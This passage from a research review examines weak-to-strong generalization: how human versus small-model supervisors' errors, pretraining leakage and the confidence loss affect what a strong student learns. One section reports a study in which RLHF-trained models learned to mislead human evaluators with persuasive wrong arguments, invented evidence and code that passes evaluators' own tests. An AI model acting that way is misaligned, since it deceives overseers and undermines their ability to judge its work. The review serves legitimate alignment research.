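The data should improve as long as the supervisor picks the better response more than half the time. Because each new student starts from a fresh copy, it does not inherit errors from the previous one. With small models as supervisors, refinement beat DPO in all four settings the team tried. The comparisons were necessary because replacing demonstrations without comparing them first lowered performance.

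Refinement still depends on the student writing something better than its supervisor did. A student that had learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new prompts would make the same mistakes, and the supervisor would have nothing better to choose.

For the human study, the researchers hired online workers to write responses to 1,000 general instructions, giving them one to two minutes for each response and then 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. The researchers ran two rounds, collecting 1,000 comparisons per method in each, and had GPT-4o judge the resulting 70B students.

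The methods ranked in the same order as with small models. Refinement improved the student in both rounds, while DPO either improved it slowly or improved it quickly and then levelled off. In more than 20% of comparisons in each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the student's response was better than the human one. One worker explained "random forest" as an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced this with the student's description of the machine learning method.

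The human results differed from the small-model results and most resembled a simulation in which the demonstrations were unreliable but the comparisons were reliable. The workers wrote poor answers under time pressure but could still recognise good ones, so the small models were a reasonable substitute for them as writers but were worse judges than the workers. This comparison is loose because the human study used a somewhat different set of instructions and did not match the accuracy of the two kinds of supervisor.

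Hurried workers only partly resemble experts facing work beyond their ability. Someone with one minute to write an answer makes slips and omissions, most of which would disappear with another ten minutes. An expert who lacks the concepts to understand a result would still be wrong after a week, and colleagues with the same training might be wrong in the same way. The "random forest" mistake is closer to the expert's kind of error, since the worker apparently did not know the term, but the worker could have corrected it with any reference book.

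Each worker wrote about 15 responses, so the dataset needed roughly 67 people, and one person's misconception could affect only about 1.5% of it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time limits may not reproduce errors caused by limited ability, and suggest competition mathematics or programming as a closer test.

### Measuring shared mistakes

A more direct approach is to measure how far supervisor and student make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading here because two accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. A measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues developed to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

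error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A supervisor and a student agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student on 80%. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so they should agree on 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, their error consistency is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. An error consistency of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

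*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer does not fully agree with one that is 99% sure.

They then ran weak-to-strong training on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor's errors were to each student's. The more similar the errors, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85.

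Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its supervisor has more to gain and is likely to make different mistakes. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, or about 12% of the remaining variation. The relationship persists but is modest, and they caution that it does not establish cause.

Their results are also some evidence against the idea that weak labels only elicit what the student already knows. The supervisors had trained on the task and were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than the untrained students. Training on weak labels improved the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 11.2 points for training on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.46. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, the students trained on weak labels were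 right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, although some of these answers could have been lucky guesses.

A human supervisor could therefore be more useful than a small model of the same accuracy if the human's errors overlap less with the student's. People have experience of the world that no language model shares, so their errors might differ more from the student's. But people also wrote most of the text the student was trained on, and it may have learned their misconceptions. Goel and colleagues compared models only with other models, so their data cannot show whether human errors overlap less.

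They did find that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to those of their peers, even when different companies had built them. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and harder questions did not explain it. They also cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues that found an early sign that image models make more human-like mistakes when trained on more data. If the same is true of language models, students will share more of their human supervisors' errors as training data grows.

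Shared errors are a problem for comparisons as well as labels. Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found, after controlling for accuracy, that the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A person who shares a student's misconception would presumably also have trouble noticing it.

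### How well models can predict people

The pessimists' argument requires not only overlapping errors but also a student that can predict what a person will say, including when the person is wrong.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. People regularly depart from the best choice in many of the tasks, such as gambles, so good predictions must capture some of their mistakes. However, Centaur needed a large amount of human data, and predicting choices in short experiments is easier than predicting how an expert will misjudge a long proof.

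Much simpler methods can predict some human judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience to decide whether AI-written programs were correct. In a pilot, these evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore wrote an automatic rule that approves any program passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, and compared its verdicts with human verdicts.

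| Compared with one person's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's verdict | 0.63 |
| The rule based on two easy tests | 0.59 |
| Whether the program is actually correct | 0.49 |

The rule predicted people's verdicts better than the truth did, and almost as well as another person could. In this situation, a student that fits its labels closely would learn to imitate the supervisor. The researchers designed the rule after watching how such evaluators worked, whereas a student would have to discover it from the labels. But the rule is simple, and a capable model would already have read a lot about how programmers test code.

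Averaging more verdicts on each program would make the labels more accurate, but the easy tests would still predict the labels better than correctness does. If the evaluators are interchangeable, a standard correction for noise divides each of the last two correlations by the square root of 0.63. The average verdict of a very large group would then correlate at about 0.74 with the easy tests and 0.62 with correctness.

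There is less evidence that training on human mistakes makes language models repeat them. For this claim, Canavan and colleagues, who list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth, cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025). Wang, Yue and Chen fine-tuned three models on 50,000 answers taken from educational websites, roughly half of them wrong. Average scores on six mathematics tests fell for all three models, from 37.4% to 20.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.3% to 16.1% for DeepSeek-Math-7B, and from 37.8% to 35.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When trained only on answers that GPT-4o judged correct, all three models improved slightly.

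This shows that bad answers can make a capable model worse than it was before training. But other language models had extracted and rewritten the website answers, so many of the errors may not have been human. Wang and colleagues also measured only accuracy, not whether the students repeated particular mistakes. Their own method, which trained models to criticise the same flawed answers, worked better and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 48.6%. But GPT-4o wrote the criticisms, so this was not weak supervision.

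### Mistakes that average out

Human errors may also help the student if they vary from person to person. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models only to predict the next move in online games between human players rated below a chosen level.

A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of around 1,500, and so did one trained on games by players rated up to 1,300. The models reached these ratings when they almost always played the move they assigned the highest probability. When they instead chose moves in proportion to their probabilities, as the players had done collectively, their advantage over the players disappeared.

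Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always plays the most common move gets it right every time, because only 10% of players make each mistake. If instead 45% of players make the same mistake and 40% still find the best move, the second model will make that mistake every time and do worse than the players it learned from.

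The chess results are consistent with this. A third model, trained on games between players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data were less varied, which they think explains the failure. Better players may make fewer careless errors that averaging can remove, and the same could be true of a group of experts supervising difficult work.

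Unlike a strong student, these models started with no knowledge of chess and learned everything from the games. Their results show that a model trained only to predict people can outperform each of those people, but not that it can exceed what the group collectively knows. The researchers say explicitly that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

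Much of any gain from human labels could still come from removing individual slips, as in the SciQ test with random flips. An experiment with many human supervisors should therefore compare the student with both the majority answer and the average person.

### Mistakes that training creates

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples, so the student cannot affect the labels. People who supervise an AI assistant instead judge responses that training has already shaped to win approval, so their error rate can change during training.

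Wen and colleagues measured this change on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about a story of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two options and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared verdicts on responses from before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded apparent quality. The reward came from two different reward models for the story questions and from the easy-test rule for programming.

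| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, easy-test rule | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the responses were correct, but evaluators approved them more often. The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes on the story questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

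An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than guessing. If such verdicts became training labels, a model that always gave the wrong answer would match more of them than one that always gave the right answer. The argument for elicitation assumes that weak labels are right more often than wrong, which would not hold here. A small supervisor that labels a fixed set of science questions cannot reproduce this problem.

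The experiment has serious flaws, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short excerpt, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that cannot find the right answer, and is not rewarded for finding it, can learn little except how to sound convincing.

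Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two settings. In programming, they found that the problem descriptions were cut short in roughly a third of cases, but they were less confident that this explained the result.

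The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators who lack time to check a long text, and that truncating inputs is common in practice. The first point has some force here, because supervisors of superhuman AI will often be unable to check the evidence. But a superhuman model would have information that its supervisors lack, so the model being trained should have had the full story. The rerun gave the full story to both models, so neither experiment tested a trained model that had the full story with a reward model that did not.

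The evaluators' mistakes are evidence about how people respond to persuasive wrong answers, but the experiment provides much less evidence about how often ordinary training will produce them.

### Which way the difference cuts

On easy tasks with many independent workers, small models probably give too pessimistic a picture of human supervision. People's mistakes vary and tend to average out, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. On work that people cannot check, the evidence suggests that small models give too optimistic a picture. Evaluators rely on similar shortcuts, which a model can learn and persuasive answers can exploit. This second case is closer to supervising a superhuman model, but the evidence for it comes from a few tasks and one disputed experiment.

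A matched experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would collect labels from people and from a small model on the same difficult questions, adjust the two sets to the same accuracy, and train a copy of the same student on each. Several people would answer each question, to distinguish individual slips from shared misconceptions. If the student copied more of the shared human errors than of the small model's errors, and recovered less of the gap as a result, the original results would be too optimistic for the reason Burns and colleagues gave. Giving some people more time would show whether hurried workers are a fair substitute for people who have reached the limit of their understanding.

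## Whether the student must have met the task in pretraining

PGR counts every point by which a student outperforms its supervisor, including points the student could have scored before it saw any weak labels. If pretraining already taught the student the task, those points may account for most of the gain.

### What the student could do beforehand

Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model scores 90%, and the student scores 84% from a plain prompt. This zero-shot score already closes 0.8 of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If training on weak labels raises the student to 87%, its PGR is 0.9, but the training added only three of the six points that remained. If training lowers the student to 81%, its PGR is still 0.7, even though it did better without the labels.

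A simple correction is to measure from the zero-shot score whenever it is higher than the supervisor's:

corrected PGR = (student's score − zero-shot score) / (strong ceiling − zero-shot score)

The first student then gets 0.5 and the second −0.5. If the zero-shot score is lower than the supervisor's, the ordinary formula applies.

An experiment on chess puzzles shows how much this baseline can matter. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with maximum difficulty ratings between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than they had without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Without the zero-shot score, their results on hard puzzles could have been mistaken for generalization from easy ones.

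The correction measures what the labels added, not where the student's ability came from. A student may do well when prompted because its pretraining data included answers to similar questions, or because it can work the answers out. A low zero-shot score is also ambiguous, because a base model may have learned the answers but fail to follow the prompt.

The unsupervised elicitation experiments by Wen and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Their Llama base models scored higher after fine-tuning on labels they had produced themselves than with a carefully optimised prompt. Scores rose from about 60% to 90.9% on TruthfulQA, from 50% to 68.0% on judging which response was more helpful and harmless, and from 48% to 77.0% on checking solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers cite the low zero-shot scores as one reason to worry less about leakage, but the improvement weakens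 this argument, since models that scored near chance evidently had a good deal of usable knowledge.

### Prompts that contain weak labels

In the 2023 experiments, zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes and improved sharply for the largest. The prompts were simple. For example, the SciQ prompt was an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question was correct and 0 otherwise. PGR on the language tasks also rose with student size, and part of that rise may reflect ability that prompting alone could bring out. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that easily elicited knowledge may partly explain their high PGRs.

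They also tried weak supervision without training, by prompting the student with five examples labelled by the weak model. These prompts worked less well than prompts with five correct labels, and better supervisors gave better results. Wrong examples therefore affect even a model that knows the task well. For small students, prompting did much worse than fine-tuning on weak labels. For the largest, it matched or outperformed plain fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

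The researchers expected leakage to help prompting more than fine-tuning because a prompt may work especially well when the model assigns a high probability to the task appearing in text. If so, today's prompting results are a worse guide to future models than today's fine-tuning results. They hoped to test this conjecture later. A direct test would need two tasks on which the ceiling model does equally well, only one of which appears in the pretraining data, so researchers would have to know what that data contains.

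### Image models that never saw a label

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment by using students whose pretraining included no correct answers. The task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and the students were image models trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, which uses two versions of a network. The first receives both small and large crops of an image, while the second receives only large ones. Training makes the first network's output match the second's, and the second's weights are a running average of the first's. To match well, the first network has to extract information from a small crop that also applies to the larger image.

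The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. It labelled photographs from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers trained linear probes on the DINO models' activations with 40,000 of these labels. They tested the probes on the remaining 10,000 photographs.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
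| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet. A DINO model cannot respond to a prompt, and guessing among 1,000 categories would be right about 0.1% of the time, so no zero-shot ability inflates these scores. This is good evidence that a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen anyone perform the task. The better student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. This is weak evidence about scale, because there were only two students and their architectures differed.

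The researchers' claim that the experiment is free of pretraining leakage holds for labels, which DINO never saw, but people had still shaped the pretraining data. *DINOv2* (2023) lists DINO's training data as ImageNet, whose creators collected photographs to fill its categories, with roughly 1,280 training images for each. A rare species of bird can therefore appear as often as a common household object, which would not happen in a random sample of photographs. Because DINO learns which images are alike, it is more likely to separate categories that are so evenly represented.

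The labels may also have influenced the method. According to *DINOv2*, developers of most self-supervised image methods checked their progress against ImageNet validation scores. They could therefore have kept design choices that happened to suit ImageNet's categories, even though their networks never trained on the labels.

The ceiling may also be too low. In the *DINOv2* comparison, a smaller DINO network scored about 79% on ImageNet, probably because its classifier learned from many more labelled images than the 40,000 used here. With a ceiling of 79%, the ViT-B/8 student's PGR would be about 0.34. The lower ceiling still suits a comparison of correct and weak labels on the same number of images, but it isn't the best the model could do.

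The experiment also does not address imitation. The probes could use only features that DINO had already learned, which may have made AlexNet's particular mistakes hard to copy. A more demanding test would pretrain a model on unsorted photographs and then train both its features and the probe.

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found similar gains with other image models on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Students trained only on a weaker network's predictions outperformed that network in all five pairings of student and supervisor. In one pairing, the supervisor had 72.4% accuracy and the student reached 77.9%, compared with 79.9% when the student network was trained on correct labels. Across the five pairings, standard training gave PGRs between about 0.48 and 0.84.

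These networks are much smaller than language models, and their ceilings came from training on CIFAR-100 from scratch. If the students also started from scratch, none of the gain can have come from pretraining. But the supervisor may have labeled the images it trained on, as in ordinary knowledge distillation and unlike in the 2023 design. If so, the labels were more accurate than the supervisor's test score suggests, and the PGRs are too high.

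### Skills that nobody demonstrated

A model can learn a skill from text written by people who lack that skill. For example, blogs show how people write and often reveal whether the author is a man or a woman. A model trained to predict this text may learn to connect style with gender, even if its training data never shows someone guessing an author's gender from style. Such knowledge is latent because the pretraining data contains the relevant facts but few or no demonstrations of the skill.

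Wen and colleagues tested this skill. After training on its own labels, their model reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

Their method chooses those labels by scoring how well a complete set fits together:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the pretrained model given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some that lower it, which helps it escape a poor starting point.

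They illustrate the score with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same opposing claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Only one statement in each pair can be true, but a labelling in which lying and cheating are the harmless options would still be consistent. The model selects honesty and correct code because that combination fits the concept of harmlessness it learned in pretraining.

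*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this dependence. It describes several self-improvement methods as searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. The model serves as a prior, an initial estimate of how plausible different answers are. The paper argues that a pretrained language model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data. On this account, the method should work when the task follows a pattern that is already likely under the prior, as author gender apparently did, and fail when the task follows an arbitrary rule, like the preference for poems that mention the sun.

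The gender task is evidence that a model's latent knowledge can exceed human performance and still be easy to elicit. It is weaker evidence about human supervision, because the annotators' labels that the researchers put in prompts were only 53.8% accurate. About 26 of the 48 were right, compared with about 24 expected from guessing. Those labels gave a student very little information, so their failure does not show that moderately accurate human labels would fail too.

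In other tests, correct or high-quality labels gave the model something it could not find alone. The same team trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of responses, using either production-quality human labels or the model's own labels. On two difficult test sets, one of conversations and one of mathematics, most reward models scored close to chance. A model based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on the human labels reached 66%. The researchers say this is because unsupervised methods cannot exceed the abilities a model already has. Human labels may have taught this model part of the task, or directed it to a concept that was not salient enough for the search to find.

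### Improvement without any pretraining

Theorists have constructed students that outperform their supervisors without pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has a small first layer and the student a much larger one. The student starts with no knowledge of the task, but it has many more random features to combine. It can learn the main pattern in the weak labels before it learns the supervisor's errors, so training has to stop early.

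Related results suggest that this holds in more than one model. Oh, Song and Yun prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a small nonlinear image network can outperform the linear network that supervises it. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* finds that the student's advantage can be large enough to change its scaling law, which describes how test error falls as resources such as data grow.

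The random-feature result is limited, because Medvedev and colleagues show that in their setting a supervisor whose answers are barely better than chance cannot produce an accurate student. Such a supervisor can produce one in Wu and Sahai's construction, partly because the tasks differ. A classifier only needs to put each example on the right side of a boundary, whereas Medvedev and colleagues measure the error of numerical predictions. Wu and Sahai also give their student features that emphasise the correct answer, as an idealised version of what pretraining might supply, and these features let it learn from a much fainter signal in the labels.

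### Pretraining as a starting point

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining is essential for large language models. They represent the task as a direction in d-dimensional space, and the correct answer for an input depends only on how far the input lies along that direction. The supervisor uses a different direction that is partly aligned with the correct one, and the student adjusts its own direction after each weakly labelled example. The correlation between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

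A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the correct one. Yao and colleagues show that a student starting from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the answers have no simple linear or quadratic trend and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension d. They adapt a result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues.

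They represent pretraining as a search for the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is detectable and sufficiently close to the correct one, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the correct answer despite errors in the labels. After T steps, its expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most approximately

rᵀ × (2 − 2τ) + (1 − rᵀ) × (step-size error + 2φ²/μ²)

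Here r is slightly below 1, and τ is the correlation at the edge of the favourable region. The quantity φ measures how much the supervisor's errors distort the training signal, and μ measures the strength of the pull towards the correct direction. As training continues, the first term shrinks and the second approaches a fixed limit. Halving φ cuts its contribution to that limit by three quarters, but pretraining does not remove it.

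A simpler calculation shows how pretraining and weak labels can complement each other. Suppose the student's initial direction has a correlation of 0.4 with the correct one, the supervisor's has 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. The direction halfway between them has a correlation of about 0.58, better than either. If the student starts at 0 instead, the halfway direction has a correlation of about 0.35, worse than the supervisor's. If the student starts at 0.4 but has the same kind of error as the supervisor, the halfway direction reaches only about 0.45. This case matters for human supervisors, since pretraining may have given the student their misconceptions.

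The theorem limits the student's distance from the correct answer, so it guarantees that the student beats its supervisor only when the supervisor is farther away than that limit. Yao and colleagues can also prove the result only for a small region, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the correct direction in their examples. In simulations, the favourable region extended to about 50 degrees.

One of those simulations shows why a zero-shot baseline is needed. The supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the correct direction. Students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 outperformed it, while a student that started at 0.1 did not. But before training, the two successful students were already closer to the correct direction than the supervisor. In another simulation, the worst-prepared student started with a larger error than the supervisor's and still outperformed it when the learning rate was suitable,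 so the weak labels must have contributed.

### Why the theories disagree

The random-feature results and the impossibility result make different assumptions about the task and the amount of data. In the random-feature models, the student can learn the main pattern by adjusting one layer. In the model used by Yao and colleagues, the student has to find a hidden direction, and its random starting point gives it almost no information about that direction. More data could eventually help. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) reports that standard training on such problems needs a number of examples that grows as d^(p−1), where p is greater than 2 and measures how deeply the signal is hidden. With d = 10,000 and p = 3, that is on the order of 100 million examples, while the impossibility result covers only a fixed multiple of 10,000.

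Yao and colleagues also see no contradiction. They accept that in some settings a student can improve on its supervisor without pretraining, and argue that pretraining makes such improvement reliable on the complex tasks that language models perform.

Their impossibility result does not establish the pessimists' case about leakage, which needs a situation where correct labels produce a good student and weak labels do not. In the impossibility result, both kinds of label fail. When both succeed, the student has been pretrained only on unlabelled inputs, with no examples of anyone performing the task. The theory therefore requires relevant structure in the pretraining data, but not human demonstrations.

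Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed the right direction down to a small subspace. Weak labels then identify the direction within it, and the number of examples required depends on the size of the subspace rather than the whole space. If the subspace has 100 dimensions out of 10,000, the leading term in their result is 100^(3/2), or 1,000 examples, before constants and logarithmic factors.

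This theorem makes the elicitation argument precise, but it does not prove a gain in accuracy. The main advantage it shows is that the student learns the task without losing other abilities. Under the theorem, the student's error in finding the direction does not fall below the supervisor's. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor is already well aligned with the task and that nearly all of the training inputs come from the relevant subspace. Awano and Suzuki confirmed their results on synthetic data, not on language models.

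| Theory | What the student has at the start | What weak labels add |
|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | Many random features | The main pattern of the task, along with the supervisor's errors |
| Yao and colleagues | A direction close to the correct one | A pull towards the correct direction, limited by the supervisor's bias |
| Awano and Suzuki | A small subspace that contains the correct direction | The direction itself, no more accurately than the supervisor has it |

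### Following a model through pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested how the improvement develops in real language models. They used 154 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from throughout the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. The tasks were to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two responses. Smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B supplied the weak labels, and each student trained once on 4,000 examples.

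Students from the earliest checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors. For Pythia, this was true of roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Accuracy then rose quickly before levelling off and fluctuating. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of its pretraining. Students apparently did not need most of pretraining to outperform their supervisors.

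The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the better response. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and task. It predicted the students' accuracy better than the model's loss on held-out text, the usual measure of pretraining progress. This fits the idea that weak labels work better once the relevant concept is salient.

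These experiments show that students need some pretraining on these tasks, but they don't show what that pretraining must contain. Later checkpoints have been trained on more human judgments about helpful and harmless behaviour, but they have also learned more grammar, facts and general concepts. An early checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model may also be less capable than a fully trained 1-billion-parameter model, and so not yet a strong student. Comparing each student with its ceiling as well as its supervisor would help distinguish a failure of weak labels from a general inability to learn the task.

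Progress through pretraining may also be less steady than these curves suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solve a problem or copy a superficial pattern. In one test, the answers to a series of arithmetic examples were 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the count. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The team found similar swings in how well models distinguished what is true from what merely sounds true, and in how they generalized from fine-tuning.

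They did not test weak supervision, but their results suggest that a PGR measured at one checkpoint may be unrepresentative. Yao and colleagues attribute the late fluctuations in their students to errors in the weak labels. Changes in the underlying models could also cause them.

### Testing work that no person has done

Researchers can test weak supervision on work that no person has done by having a model try to prove theorems that nobody has proved before. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check whether every step is correct.

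One such experiment could ask people or small models to judge proposed proofs that are too difficult for them to judge reliably. Researchers would train a strong student on these verdicts as weak labels, and use Lean's verdicts to train the ceiling model and score the test. They would choose problems first solved after the student's pretraining data ends, to exclude solutions it has read. They would also record the student's verdicts before this training, because a model that can write such proofs may already be good at checking them.

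A good result would support the claim that weak labels can extend a familiar concept to unfamiliar work. It would not show that the concept itself can be latent, because mathematicians have written a lot about what makes a proof valid. If the student had learned to write proofs through reinforcement learning, it might also have trained on a proof checker's verdicts. Those verdicts would be correct supervision on nearly the same task, which could inflate PGR as pretraining leakage does.

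Experiments with controlled pretraining data would separate these possibilities more clearly. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a modest-sized model, replacing human demonstrations of one task with other text in the second copy's data. They would then train each copy on the same weak labels and, separately, on correct ones. If the second copy matched the first with correct labels but did much worse with weak ones, leakage would explain the difference. If it did worse with both kinds of labels, the removed text would have contained something the model needs for the task itself.

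The tools for such a test exist. All of the pretraining data for OLMo 3 and Apertus is public, and *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* shows that selecting pretraining data can change how a model generalizes. The hardest step would be finding every indirect demonstration of the task. For instance, a filter that removes science quizzes could miss a forum argument in which one person corrects another's chemistry, which would teach much the same skill.

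## Whether methods that reduce imitation depend on what pretraining supplied

Several training methods make a student less likely to copy its supervisor. Most of them replace some of the supervisor's answers with the student's own, and a student whose pretraining data contained nothing like the task may have few good answers. Pretraining leakage would be less of a concern if the methods also worked for such a student.

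### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning moves the student's predictions towards the weak labels. The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves them towards a blend of the weak label and the student's current answer. For a yes-or-no item, it is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly a prediction fits a target, and the weight α controls how much the student's own answer counts. The same loss can be written as the cross-entropy between f and a single target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

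Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1.

| α | Target | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tuning) | 0.3 | Large push down |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | Small push down |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | Slight push up |

Burns and colleagues used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α from zero over the first 20% of training, so students learned mainly from the weak labels at the start. They set the cutoff for rounding so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which matched their balanced datasets. This choice of cutoff usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases, and it is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

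The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. They also overfitted less. Choosing the stopping point with correct answers instead of weak labels added about 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

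The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little or hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. EleutherAI replicated the experiments with open models and tried several changes to the training. Only a version of this loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

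Nothing in the formula indicates which model is right. If the correct answer in the example is "no", an α of 0.75 strengthens the student's mistake. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so

share only the student gets right − share only the supervisor gets right = student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student is right 75% of the time, with unrelated errors, they disagree on 45% of items, and the student is right in two thirds of those cases. If the student is right only 55% of the time, they disagree on 49% of items and the student is right in fewer than half of those, so backing the student does more harm than good. This would explain why the method fails with small students and small gaps.

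Whether the confidence term helps depends on the student's accuracy once the term takes effect, which can be well above its zero-shot baseline. Goel and colleagues used the same loss with students that were, on average, less accurate than their supervisors before training, and the students still ended up more accurate. Early training on weak labels can apparently bring out enough of a student's knowledge to make its answers worth reinforcing.

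Burns and colleagues describe the loss as pulling the student towards what the pretrained model "already internally knows". Their largest students could do many of the language tasks from a short prompt, and leakage is one likely reason. Part of the rise from 25% to 80% may therefore depend on leakage, but their experiments cannot show how much.

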